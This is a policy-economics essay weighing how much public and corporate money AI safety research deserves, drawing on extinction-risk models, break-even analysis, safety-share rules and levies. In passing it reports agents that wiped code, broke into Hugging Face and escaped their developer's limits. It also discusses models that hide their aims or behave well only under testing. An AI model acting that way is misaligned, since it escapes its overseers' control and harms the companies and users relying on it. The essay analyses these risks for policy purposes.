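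Chevalier's estimate is rough, and a less effective asteroid program would imply a higher value per life. It also measures what Congress paid rather than what the protection was worth. The public seems to want more. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense. She suggests voters may find such small probabilities hard to judge, and AI risk is even harder because experts disagree about the probability.

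By her figure, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth $7,500 per person, or $375 a year over 20 years, which is about 0.4% of GDP. The asteroid comparison lowers Jones's ceiling a great deal, but still allows spending of over $100 billion a year if the program could remove the whole risk.

Spending may also be low because countries free-ride on each other. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counts only American lives would ignore 96% of the people it protects. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, by Chevalier's estimate, and other countries spend almost nothing.

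She thinks the problem could be worse for AI. If the United States paid for alignment research, other countries could use the results for free. If it restricted its own AI development, they might speed up theirs and cancel out some of the benefit. A country acting alone therefore has a reason to prefer research over restrictions, since research is just as useful when others free-ride on it.

Chevalier and Lashkari also question whether extinction is only as bad as the sum of everyone's deaths. Jones adds up individual lives, but losing all of humanity might be worse than that, because no one would be left to carry on. Chevalier mentions that some philosophers doubt extinction is bad at all. Lashkari adds that people often dislike unknown odds more than known ones. A government with this aversion might plan for the worst plausible probability and spend more than the average estimate would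 justify.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In his paper on spending, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks whether they should build it. He imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it, and works out how long they should keep using it.

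How long people should keep using the AI depends on their risk aversion. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption per person. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra goods. They should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, since beyond that point a 1% chance of losing everything outweighs another 10% of growth.

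With a risk aversion of 1, a 10% raise is worth as much to a poor person as to a billionaire, and the multiple rises very slowly. People would then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance. If the annual risk were 2%, they wouldn't use the AI at all, even with a risk aversion of 1.

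Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take up a similar question for AI that can do all economically valuable work. "P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They break it into four steps:

- such an AI arrives (p₁)
- it takes over the most important decisions (p₂)
- its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃)
- if its goals are good at first, people can't correct them when they later go wrong (p₄)

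p(doom) is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, or about 19% if each step has a 50% chance. The fourth step allows for a disaster long after the AI takes over, whereas Jones treats the danger in his spending model as a single event.

They then compare growth of 30% a year with such an AI to 1.75% without it, and ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept. The table uses their results for a 3% discount rate.

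| Risk aversion | Extinction risk accepted for 10% growth (Jones) | Extinction risk accepted for 30% growth (Growiec and Prettner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2% | – |

(Growiec and Prettner's text gives 0.0028% for a risk aversion of 1.5, but the 0.0028 in their results is a probability, which equals 0.28%.)

Both papers show the same sharp drop once risk aversion rises above 1, because consumption alone can then improve life only up to a limit. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behavior support. But they warn that the heads of AI companies, who may make the decision, seem unusually willing to take risks.

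Much of the gap between the papers at a risk aversion of 2 comes from the different values they assign to being alive. Jones sets a year of life at six times annual consumption, to match American estimates. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero for someone who consumes the bare minimum for survival. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, as if a person could live on a dollar a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 times annual consumption. Their planner refuses tiny risks largely because of where they set zero utility.

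Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety and alignment research. Their results show that a cautious planner would give up a lot to avoid extinction. But that amount, like Jones's $100,000, is a maximum, and the risks in the table don't depend on whether research works. A planner who refused to accept a 0.28% risk might fund research, but could also decide not to build the AI.

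If medical progress from AI also halved death rates, even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25% chance of extinction, according to Jones's slides, because they would be trading one risk of death for another. Delaying AI would then mean more deaths as well as lower income. That strengthens the case for safety research that doesn't slow AI down, provided such research works. Jones cautioned that his findings on growth and risk were neither predictions nor prescriptions, according to Stanford GSB's *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024).

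## Can large spending be justified without assuming a catastrophe?

Preventing ordinary AI accidents could justify spending $10 billion a year on safety research, but it probably couldn't justify spending 1% of GDP. If accidents cost the United States $200 billion a year, research that prevented 5% of the damage would pay for a $10 billion program. If research prevented the same share, a program costing 1% of GDP would break even only if accidents cost 20% of GDP. This argument avoids the contested probability of extinction behind Jones's estimate, but it still requires estimating how much damage AI will do and how much of it research can prevent.

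### How break-even analysis works

Most cost-benefit studies estimate a program's benefits and compare them with its cost. Break-even analysis starts from the cost and calculates how large the benefit must be to cover it. Suppose a town is considering a $1 million wall against a flood that would do $50 million of damage. The wall pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a flood by two percentage points over its lifetime. Engineers who disagree about whether the reduction would be 10 points or 30 can still agree that the town should build the wall. If their estimates run from zero to four points, the analysis can't settle the matter until they find out whether the reduction would be at least two points.

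RAND applied this method to AI in March 2026, in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. The study examines whether a major national investment would be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary on *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a Society Speaks page where the public votes on related claims. It covers AI trustworthiness research, which includes privacy and fairness as well as safety. A favorable result would therefore not show that AI safety research alone breaks even, since much of the benefit might come from fewer privacy breaches.

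The sum in RAND's analysis is $10 billion. As an annual budget, that would be about three times what the US government spends on all non-defense AI research and development, and about 40 times the high estimate of what the United States and Britain now spend on AI safety research.

The costs would include grants, salaries and computers, as well as the other useful work that scientists give up to join the program. Some findings might also impose a cost by persuading companies to delay products that people want. The benefits would include damage prevented, lives saved and any extra use of AI by people who have come to trust it. If each statistical life is valued at $10 million, saving 1,000 lives would offset $10 billion in costs.

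### What $10 billion would have to achieve

To break even, a program must prevent a share of AI's harm equal to its cost divided by the harm AI would do without it. A $10 billion program would have to prevent 5% of $200 billion in harm.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND publication, also uses five percent, as the reduction in accident costs in an illustration of how countries might compete. It isn't a measurement of what research can do. The harm figures below are also illustrative, not RAND's forecasts.

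| Annual harm without the program | Reduction needed to repay $10 billion a year | Reduction needed to repay 1% of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% | Impossible |
| $100 billion | 10% | Impossible |
| $200 billion | 5% | Impossible |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 33% |
| $6.5 trillion | 0.15% | 5% |

"Impossible" means the program would cost more than all the harm it could prevent. A country that expects $200 billion of damage a year should not spend $326 billion a year to avoid it, however effective the research is.

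The 5% threshold applies only if the research is certain to succeed and works immediately. If it has only a one in four chance of success, it must prevent 20% of the harm when it succeeds. If the benefits also arrive ten years after the spending, discounting them by 3% a year raises the threshold to 27%. But a good method for catching faulty agents could prevent accidents for several years. If each year's research stayed useful for five years, the threshold would fall to just under 6%.

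The required reduction also depends on the period. A government that spends $10 billion once has to prevent $10 billion of harm in total, not every year. If accidents cost $20 billion a year for a decade, it would again need to reduce that harm by 5%. The error in Jones's model seems to come from mixing up annual and total sums.

Break-even analysis also works for a rare disaster. Spending $10 billion once would break even if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point. But the chance must be at least 1% to begin with, so this version brings back some of the dispute about probabilities that the analysis is supposed to avoid.

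### The cost of ordinary accidents

Jackson argues that accidents will be common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who said that in complex systems with closely connected parts, small failures combine in ways that nobody can foresee. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because safety devices can't prevent all of them. Companies are now adding AI agents to already complex systems, and the agents act faster than people can follow.

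AI has already caused many smaller incidents. Jackson mentions agents that wiped companies' code, an agent at Meta whose instructions led to a data leak, and AI tools that disrupted commercial services. He also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Earlier work by Jackson and David Frelinger described plausible AI accidents costing from millions to billions of dollars, all well short of a global catastrophe.

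To show how such costs could add up, Jackson describes four possible futures in which AI brings large benefits but does different amounts of damage. The table adds an invented cost for each future, per $100 of benefits, and then reduces that cost by 5%.

| Future | Illustrative accident costs per $100 of benefits | Net result | Net result with costs 5% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional small accidents | $10 | +$90 | +$90.50 |
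| Larger or more frequent accidents | $96 | +$4 | +$8.80 |
| Frequent accidents that spread widely | $102 | −$2 | +$3.10 |
| Near-catastrophic damage | $150 | −$50 | −$42.50 |

Jackson uses the two middle futures to argue that safety can be a competitive advantage. One country develops advanced AI first, and another gets it later but keeps its accident costs 5% lower. In the second row, the slower country gains $8.80 a year against the leader's $4. If it starts five years late, it catches up about nine years after the leader began. In the third row, the leader loses money every year while the slower country earns a little.

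This result depends on costs and benefits being almost equal. In the first row, the same 5% advantage would take about 900 years to make up for a five-year delay. In the last row, the advantage reduces the losses but doesn't end them. Jackson presents his example as hypothetical and assumes, for simplicity, that neither country's costs change over time.

The size of the saving matters more for a research budget than who wins the race. Cutting accident costs by 5% saves only 50 cents per $100 of benefits when accidents are small, but $7.50 when they are nearly catastrophic. Jackson thinks a future with small accidents is probably the best case, and notes that accidents so far have cost fairly little and have mostly hurt the people or organizations that caused them. Today's accidents are therefore weak evidence for a $10 billion program, and the argument for it depends on what accidents will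 cost by the time the research is finished.

The market-failure argument for public research is stronger for accidents that spread from one company to others. A company that loses its own database has good reason to be more careful next time. But if its agent floods suppliers with thousands of mistaken orders, most of the damage falls on other firms. Jackson compares this to a problem that security researchers identified after the September 11 attacks, when businesses hesitated to protect themselves because a less careful neighbor could still expose them.

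Jackson's accident costs also include harm that better AI models might not reduce, such as crime committed using AI, job losses and the unrest that might follow. If half of a $200 billion total came from unemployment and unrest, a program that only made AI systems more reliable would have to cut the other half by 10% to break even.

Many of the precautions he suggests are also cheap and need little new science. People could keep some savings in an account that their AI agent can't reach. A company could cap the number of orders an agent may place in an hour, and a power company could make sure its staff still know how to run the grid by hand. If such measures prevent most accidents, the government would do better to encourage them than to fund a large research program, because the benefits of research should include only the reduction in harm beyond what simple precautions would achieve.

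Other items on his list do need research. Data centers run many customers' AI systems at once, and their operators can't easily tell which one is misbehaving, so they may have to shut down far more than they want to. Investigators also need faster ways to find the cause of an accident. A method for either task would help every operator, so it is a good candidate for a public grant.

### Proposals that start from reliability

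The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in "safety-critical neuro-symbolic research & development". Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with rules that people can read and check. On a railway, for instance, a neural network might identify signals in camera images, while a rule stops the train whenever the network's confidence score is low.

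The institute argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning are not becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. It takes no position on whether AI systems are intelligent or can reason, and considers the question a distraction from making them safe. So its argument would hold even if AI never became powerful enough to threaten humanity.

The $1.5 billion comes to $300 million a year, or 30 times CAISI's current allocation. At $10 million a life, the program would break even by saving 30 lives a year, compared with the 5,000 that airbags save. Making a few medical devices or vehicles safer might be enough. But under the plan, officials would "coordinate" investments totaling $1.5 billion, which could include money that agencies already spend under other headings.

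The larger risk is that the New Lines Institute has picked the wrong technology. Explicit rules help only when the neural network supplies accurate information. If the network classifies a red signal as green with high confidence, the rule about uncertainty won't stop the train. The most capable chatbots and agents also rely mainly on large neural networks, so the research might improve specialized equipment but do little for the systems that prompt most worries about advanced AI. An open competition for the best ways to make AI reliable would spread the risk, and neuro-symbolic projects could still win. The institute does want working groups at CAISI to develop ways of evaluating neuro-symbolic systems, which could reveal early whether the approach is working.

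The Federation of American Scientists proposes a broader program in its memo on AI assurance and security. Assurance means producing good evidence that a system will work as intended, for example by testing it under attack. The memo recommends setting federal research priorities, forming a research consortium with flexible funding, and creating a fellowship. It does not give a headline spending figure.

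The case for large spending without assuming a catastrophe rests partly on ordinary safety problems. Leading AI systems produce convincing falsehoods, and attackers can manipulate them into doing things their users never intended. The Federation of American Scientists expects these faults to become more dangerous as people use AI for medical diagnosis, financial decisions and military systems. The rest of the case is the argument that distrust slows adoption.

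Adoption could matter more than accidents in a break-even calculation. If AI added 1% to US GDP, or $326 billion a year, raising that gain by about 3% would repay spending of $10 billion a year. Matheny's warning that one major accident could end the United States' lead in AI suggests the gain might be much larger. But a research grant would increase adoption only if the research succeeded, developers applied it, and the public noticed. Publicity about newly discovered flaws might even reduce trust for a while.

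More use also means more accidents unless each use becomes safer. A program that raised adoption by 3% and left the accident rate unchanged would increase accident costs by about 3%. In Jackson's second future, where costs almost equal benefits, those added costs would cancel nearly all of the gain. Estimates of how much safety research benefits society through higher adoption should therefore subtract the cost of the extra accidents.

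### Measures that pay off either way

In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress set out a different way to deal with uncertainty in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The paper responds to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" the development of advanced AI. It focuses on AI systems that do the research needed to build better AI. The researchers think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automating this work, but are less sure how much full automation would speed up AI development or whether it would create severe risks.

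They therefore looked for policies that would have low costs or clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks turned out to be unlikely. They also wanted the policies to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the spread of existing AI or putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. Finally, they wanted to avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

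Two of the seven policy areas are mainly about developing new technology. One is resilience, meaning tools that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. The other is verification, meaning ways for rivals who don't trust each other to check that each is keeping to an agreement on AI. A third area, the government's ability to understand automated AI research, could involve research at a body such as CAISI.

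The resilience work does well on the low-regret test, since better protection for a hospital's computers is useful whether the attacker is an AI agent or a person. Verification is harder to defend by this test because it is useful mainly if countries want an agreement. It might still be cheap enough to be worth having ready.

Fist and colleagues give no overall price for their package, so no one can yet run a break-even calculation for it. "Low cost" could describe a $5 million project or a $500 million one. Their test also accepts a policy for its low cost alone, without an estimate of what it would achieve. That test is reasonable for a small precaution, but it can't justify a program the size of the one RAND examined.

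### Paying for work that companies would do anyway

Companies can often sell benefits that are easy to measure. A bank will pay for an agent that doesn't send money to the wrong account, and a hospital will pay for a diagnostic system that makes fewer mistakes. If officials choose research by its effect on reliability and adoption, they may fund the projects that companies have the best reasons to fund themselves.

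Suppose the research funded by a $10 billion program prevents $10 billion of harm, but companies would have done four-fifths of that research anyway. The program is then responsible for only $2 billion of the reduction. If the companies stop their own research when the government starts paying, they save $8 billion. The country breaks even, since it spends $2 billion more on research and avoids $2 billion more in harm, but $8 billion has been transferred from taxpayers to AI companies and their customers. If the companies continue and the government duplicates their work, the $8 billion is wasted.

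Under the market-failure argument, a government could leave product testing to developers and fund methods that help everyone, such as a way to trace an accident through several companies' agents. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that assurance won't catch up with AI's risks without outside help, and that charities have too little money and too narrow a scope to close the gap. Public money didn't crowd out private investment in biotechnology, but it may be more likely to do so in AI, where developers already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure and can hire researchers quickly.

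An agency can limit this risk by requiring grant recipients to make their results public, refusing to pay for improvements to a single company's product, and asking applicants why no business has funded the work. These rules would probably make the benefits harder to measure, because the research would be further from any product. A program that does well in a break-even analysis may therefore add less than one whose benefits are harder to measure.

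### Research on loss of control

Spending justified by ordinary accidents might also leave out the research that people worried about extinction most want. CNAS describes how military accidents led to decades of investment in testing. In 2003, for example, Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. But the testing was designed for systems that malfunction, not for misaligned models.

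If a program ranks projects by the accidents they would prevent next year, research on hidden aims in AI models will usually rank below research on faulty code or leaked data. A model waiting for a better opportunity to pursue hidden aims causes no accidents in the meantime, so detecting it has no measurable benefit until it acts.

The two kinds of research overlap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused the sort of security incident that companies already pay to avoid, and they also escaped the limits their developer had set. Better monitoring of agents would help with both problems. Research into a model's internal workings might also help, if it can explain ordinary errors as well as deception.

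Where they don't overlap, a government could set aside part of the budget for loss of control and justify it separately. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $1 billion once would break even if it lowered the chance of that loss by about 3 in 10 million. The value of a statistical life is better suited to such a small change in risk than to the 1% risk in Jones's calculation.

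That threshold is so low that a person who puts the risk of extinction at one in 10,000, a hundredth of Jones's benchmark, could still support the spending if research removed 0.3% of that risk. This argument would not persuade Gans, who thinks the only known remedy is to slow AI down, or anyone who believes that AI can't escape human control. They can accept the case for preventing ordinary accidents and still oppose this part of the budget.

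## Should AI companies pay instead of taxpayers?

AI companies can afford to pay for safety research, and a law that made all of them contribute would stop each one from waiting for its rivals to act. But a company that does the research itself can count ordinary product work as safety research. A public fund would avoid that problem, though money from the funds that Senators Mark Kelly and Bernie Sanders have proposed would go mainly to other things.

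### A fixed share for safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This is a safety share, a rule that requires a developer or government to devote a set proportion of its AI research money or computing power to safety research.

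A third of the US government's non-defense AI research and development would be $1.1 billion a year, more than four times the high estimate of what the United States and Britain now spend on safety. NSF alone would have to spend about $267 million. "Ethical use" presumably includes fairness and privacy, so the closest comparison is with all of NSF's trustworthiness research, which is only $144 million by the widest count.

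Anthropic, for one, is also far below a third. It used about 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026, according to the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. That week may not have been typical, and the figure leaves out salaries.

Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, announced the Frontier AI Safety Act in October 2026, arguing that AI poses an "existential risk". The bill would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the amounts publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. KALW's article doesn't give the percentage, define safety research or identify who would do the verifying. It also describes the bill as already introduced, but California legislators could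 not propose new bills until December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The required percentage matters a great deal. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and 6% of it on safety, a rule requiring 5% would not make it spend more on safety, while a rule requiring one-third would make it spend about $2.7 billion more.

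The law would also have to say what counts as research spending. A safety share could borrow the definition in a draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball, which counts spending "predominantly attributable" to advanced AI research under US accounting rules, including data, staff and contractors but not general overhead. Because of the word "predominantly", a data center used 60% for research might count in full, while one used 40% for research might not count at all.

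The AI Futures Project would require AI developers to set aside computing power instead of money. Semafor describes the project as a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. According to Gan's summary of the proposal, developers would reserve a minimum share of their computing power for "transparent safety research" and another for customers. They would also face limits on the models they use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk. Gan's summary doesn't include percentages for the shares.

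Regulators can count chips more easily than they can check a company's accounts, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But regulators can't determine from the number of chips or the type of use whether a training run is for safety research.

Fist and colleagues propose that the government act once automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. It would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into either making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A company could choose the second option and do no extra safety research.

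California may pass other AI laws before it considers a safety share. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Governor Gavin Newsom asked legislators in November to approve a package of AI safety measures within 30 days, before he leaves office. The recommendations CalMatters lists include emergency shutdown powers and licensed auditors, but no minimum for safety research.

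### Levies and public funds

In *AI for America*, Senator Mark Kelly proposes an AI Horizon Fund that leading AI companies would pay into. He suggests several possible revenue sources, including companies' use of power, water and land, their profits from AI advertising tools, and windfall gains from AI. The plan doesn't choose among them or set a total.

Kelly expects data centers to need more than 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity within five years. If they used all of it around the clock, the fund could raise about $4.4 billion a year from an electricity levy of one cent per kilowatt-hour. Giving 5% of that to safety research would provide $220 million, almost as much as the high estimate of current US and British spending.

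Kelly promises no such share. The fund would mainly train workers and improve energy and water infrastructure. It could also support government agencies that red-team AI models and research on responsible AI, but these would have to compete for money with apprenticeships and power lines. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) quoted a critic who wanted the plan to do more about discrimination in areas such as housing and banking. If Kelly took that advice, the money for responsible AI might have to cover more subjects.

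Kelly wants the fund's spending to be mandatory, so unlike CAISI's budget, it would not need Congress's approval each year. That would be a big advantage, because researchers could plan five-year projects without worrying about the next spending bill.

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would raise far more. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the shares of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is slightly more than 1% of US GDP.

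The bill would spend the $350 billion on direct payments and other measures to raise living standards, eventually including health care, education and housing. The direct payment of more than $1,000 a person would use nearly the whole amount, and none of the money is for safety research.

The bill might still lead AI companies to do more safety research. Seven commissioners, one representing expertise in AI safety, would run the fund and vote its shares. They could use those votes to press a developer to spend more on research. But if a delay for safety reasons lowered the value of the shares, it would also lower the payments voters receive, which would give the commissioners a reason to hesitate.

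Jones's idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research is only a suggestion. If half of the $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 went to chips, a 1% tax would raise about $3.6 billion a year, or 15 times the high estimate of current public spending. Raising 1% of GDP would require a rate of about 90%, and companies would then buy far fewer chips.

Newsom's expert panel has a more modest idea, a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud service that safety researchers might be able to use. But the surcharge would make audits more expensive, giving companies another reason to buy the cheapest ones the law allows. A charge on chips or electricity wouldn't have that effect.

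### Voluntary money

Companies and donors can also give money without a new law, but gifts from AI wealth can shrink when safety research is most needed. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of shares in an AI company and gives away 5% of their value each year. If a serious accident halves the share price, the annual gift falls from $50 million to $25 million, even though the accident strengthens the case for safety research.

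This dependence could grow. Anthropic filed to go public the same week KALW reported on Becker's bill, and the station expected it to be the largest stock market debut ever. Sanders's fund would have the same weakness because it would hold the same kind of shares.

A company's own promise may also shrink as a share of its resources. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of its starting stock equals only 1.25% of its stock four years later. A law could instead apply the safety share to each year's total.

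### Customers or capability research?

If a developer has to do more safety research, the computing power must come from somewhere. Gan's model compares two sources, customers and capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The model divides a single company's computing power into three shares:

x + s + i = 1

Gan starts with 50% going to capability research (x), 5% to safety research (s) and 45% to customers (i). At these shares, the company takes 18 months to progress from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control along the way.

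The danger at any moment is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is how capable the AI is, and speed is how fast F rises. The term h(F) is the risk from each month spent at that level of capability, while k(F) is the risk from each further gain. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but it also adds months of exposure at each level.

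Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 × y a month, where

y = ½ + ½√(s / 5%)

Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for example when the company studies models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated computing power, which has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.77% almost triples that computing power but speeds up learning by only 36%. After 18 months, safety knowledge would have cut the hazard to about 12% of its level without that knowledge, compared with 21% at a 5% share.

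Gan then adds a regulator who wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the 18 months, and the company can be at most a year late in reaching each level of capability. The delay limit stands in for a rival that might overtake the company.

Taking computing power from customers immediately makes their service worse. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when the company finishes that research and can give its chips to customers. The answer therefore depends on how much of the computing power from those chips customers could use.

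| Customers' share after the 18 months | Hazard removed per unit of service lost, if customers give up computing power | Hazard removed if capability research gives it up | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed chips) | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% (they can use none of them) | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking computing power from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good options when the customers' later share is 63.5%. Only customers should give up computing power when their share is above this threshold, but capability research should give up some too when it is below. The threshold rises if the regulator asks customers to give up more, because each further cut in service hurts them more.

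Which source is cheaper also depends on how the company divides its computing power at the start. Gan interprets Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its spending on computing power was for something other than serving paying customers. If capability research had a share that large, it would be the cheaper source even if customers could use every freed chip. But the 73% may include other uses, such as serving free users and safety research itself, so it isn't enough to determine where Anthropic should find the computing power.

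In Gan's main case, taking computing power from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, as long as safety research gets more of it early on, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the probability falls to 14%. In both cases, total hazard over the period falls by about half.

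These percentages come from a calibrated model rather than from measurements. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. That example also includes a judgment that a more cautious approach would lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well, so the fall to 51% can't be evidence that it does.

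The model is more useful for comparing rules. If capability research uses 50% of computing power, a rule that gives safety research a third of all research computing power would leave 25% for safety and 25% for customers. By Gan's formula, customers would lose about 25% of their services over the 18 months, more than twice the loss the regulator allows in the main case.

Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside in most of the cases he tests. The exception is when safety work also makes AI more capable. This finding strengthens the argument for a simple percentage like Becker's, but Gan assumes that a regulator can see how a company uses its computing power and enforce the rule.

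### Relabeling ordinary work

Much of what makes a model safer also makes it a better product. Training a model to follow instructions can stop it from deleting a user's files, and also makes people more willing to pay for the model. A developer that had to spend $2.7 billion more on safety could meet the one-third rule by moving that much of this kind of work into its safety budget, without running any new experiments.

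A narrow definition would make that harder. The law could, for instance, count research on detecting deception but exclude general work to improve instruction-following. But lawmakers don't know which ideas will matter, so a narrow list might exclude the best project of the next five years and still count a mediocre one that fits.

Supporters of a safety share can reply that some relabeling is tolerable. Tax authorities already check companies' claims for research credits, and auditors could examine a sample of safety projects in the same way. Public reports would also let outside researchers challenge doubtful claims. If a third of the $2.7 billion were relabeled product work, $1.8 billion of new research would remain.

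Requiring companies to publish the results would help even more, because a company is less likely to call something safety research if it would then have to share a valuable product secret. The requirement would also stop a company from meeting its quota with secret research that helps only itself. It would need some exceptions, because a paper on how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers.

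A levy prevents this kind of relabeling because the company pays the money to someone else. The government can still apply the label too broadly, as Britain's £415 million for "AI security" shows. But legislators can see and debate a public budget more easily than thousands of projects inside a private company.

### Independence and access

Researchers at AI companies can work with unreleased models, training data and many chips, and their companies can quickly shift more resources to them. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", so it could move more of that power to safety research without waiting to build a new data center. An outside group with a $10 million grant might spend months negotiating for access and still get only the public version of a model.

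The drawback of company funding is that the company decides what its researchers study and whether to publish the results. If they found a month before a model's release that it behaves well only during tests, publishing that could cost the company billions of dollars in lost sales.

Paying outsiders doesn't guarantee independence either. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit auditor METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies so that the companies continue to work with them. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. A public agency could similarly decide who receives research money from a levy.

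The best arrangement would probably have companies contribute both money and access to their models. A public agency could choose which outside researchers receive access. A university team might then test an unreleased model on the company's machines without needing the company to approve the research question. The company would still need security rules, because a stolen model could do more harm than the research prevents.

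### Fairness to taxpayers

There is an obvious case for making AI companies pay for safety research, since they create the risks and collect the profits. It seems unfair that a nurse who never uses chatbots should pay taxes to make a company's chatbot safer.

But the nurse also benefits if the research prevents a catastrophe, as do people in other countries and the customers of developers that the law doesn't cover. If only California's companies had to pay, rivals elsewhere could use the published results for free. This supports a national rule, and perhaps some public money as well.

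Taxpayers would still cover part of the cost if companies had to pay. US companies can deduct research costs from their taxable profits. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, a profitable company that spent an extra $1 billion on safety would pay about $210 million less in tax, unless it cut other research to pay for it. Companies would also pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices or worse service.

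The question of who pays matters more for a larger program. Spending $1.1 billion a year would cost about $3 per American, so it would be hard to justify delaying useful research over who pays. Spending 1% of GDP would cost about $960 per American. At that price, most voters would probably want AI companies to pay, but a levy large enough to raise the money would change how much AI the companies build.

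## Could researchers use that much money well?

AI safety researchers could probably make good use of another $100 million a year now, and of $10 billion a year after several years of growth. They could not use 1% of US GDP well any time soon. A field's absorptive capacity, the amount of money it can use well in a given period, depends on its people, computing power and ideas, and AI safety is short of all three. AI agents can now do some of the research, but the evidence that they do it well comes mostly from problems whose answers are easy to score.

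### What each sum would buy

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* counts about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025 at organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the others worked on policy, forecasting or advocacy. The count leaves out many people at universities and AI companies. The careers group 80,000 Hours tries to include them and estimates that "several thousand" people work on major AI risks, though not all of them do technical research.

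A researcher costs roughly $500,000 a year, including overheads and modest computing power. NIST's budget request for CAISI is about $470,000 per new position. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, which would be $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year before overheads.

The table shows what each sum would buy if all of it went on one thing.

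| Annual sum | Researchers, at $500,000 each | Leading models trained, at $500 million each | AI research agents running nonstop, at $22 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 200 | One-fifth of one | About 520 |
| $10 billion | 20,000 | 20 | About 52,000 |
| 1% of US GDP ($326 billion) | 652,000 | About 650 | About 1.7 million |

The $500 million for a leading model is a round figure. The $22 is the hourly cost of an AI agent's work, including the models it trained, in an experiment from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

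Hiring 200 people would enlarge the technical field of 600 by a third, which looks feasible within a year or two. Adding 20,000 would take about 16 years if the field grew by 25% a year, roughly its recent rate, or nine years if it started from 3,000 people. High salaries could speed this up by attracting machine-learning engineers, but someone would still have to teach them what the open problems are.

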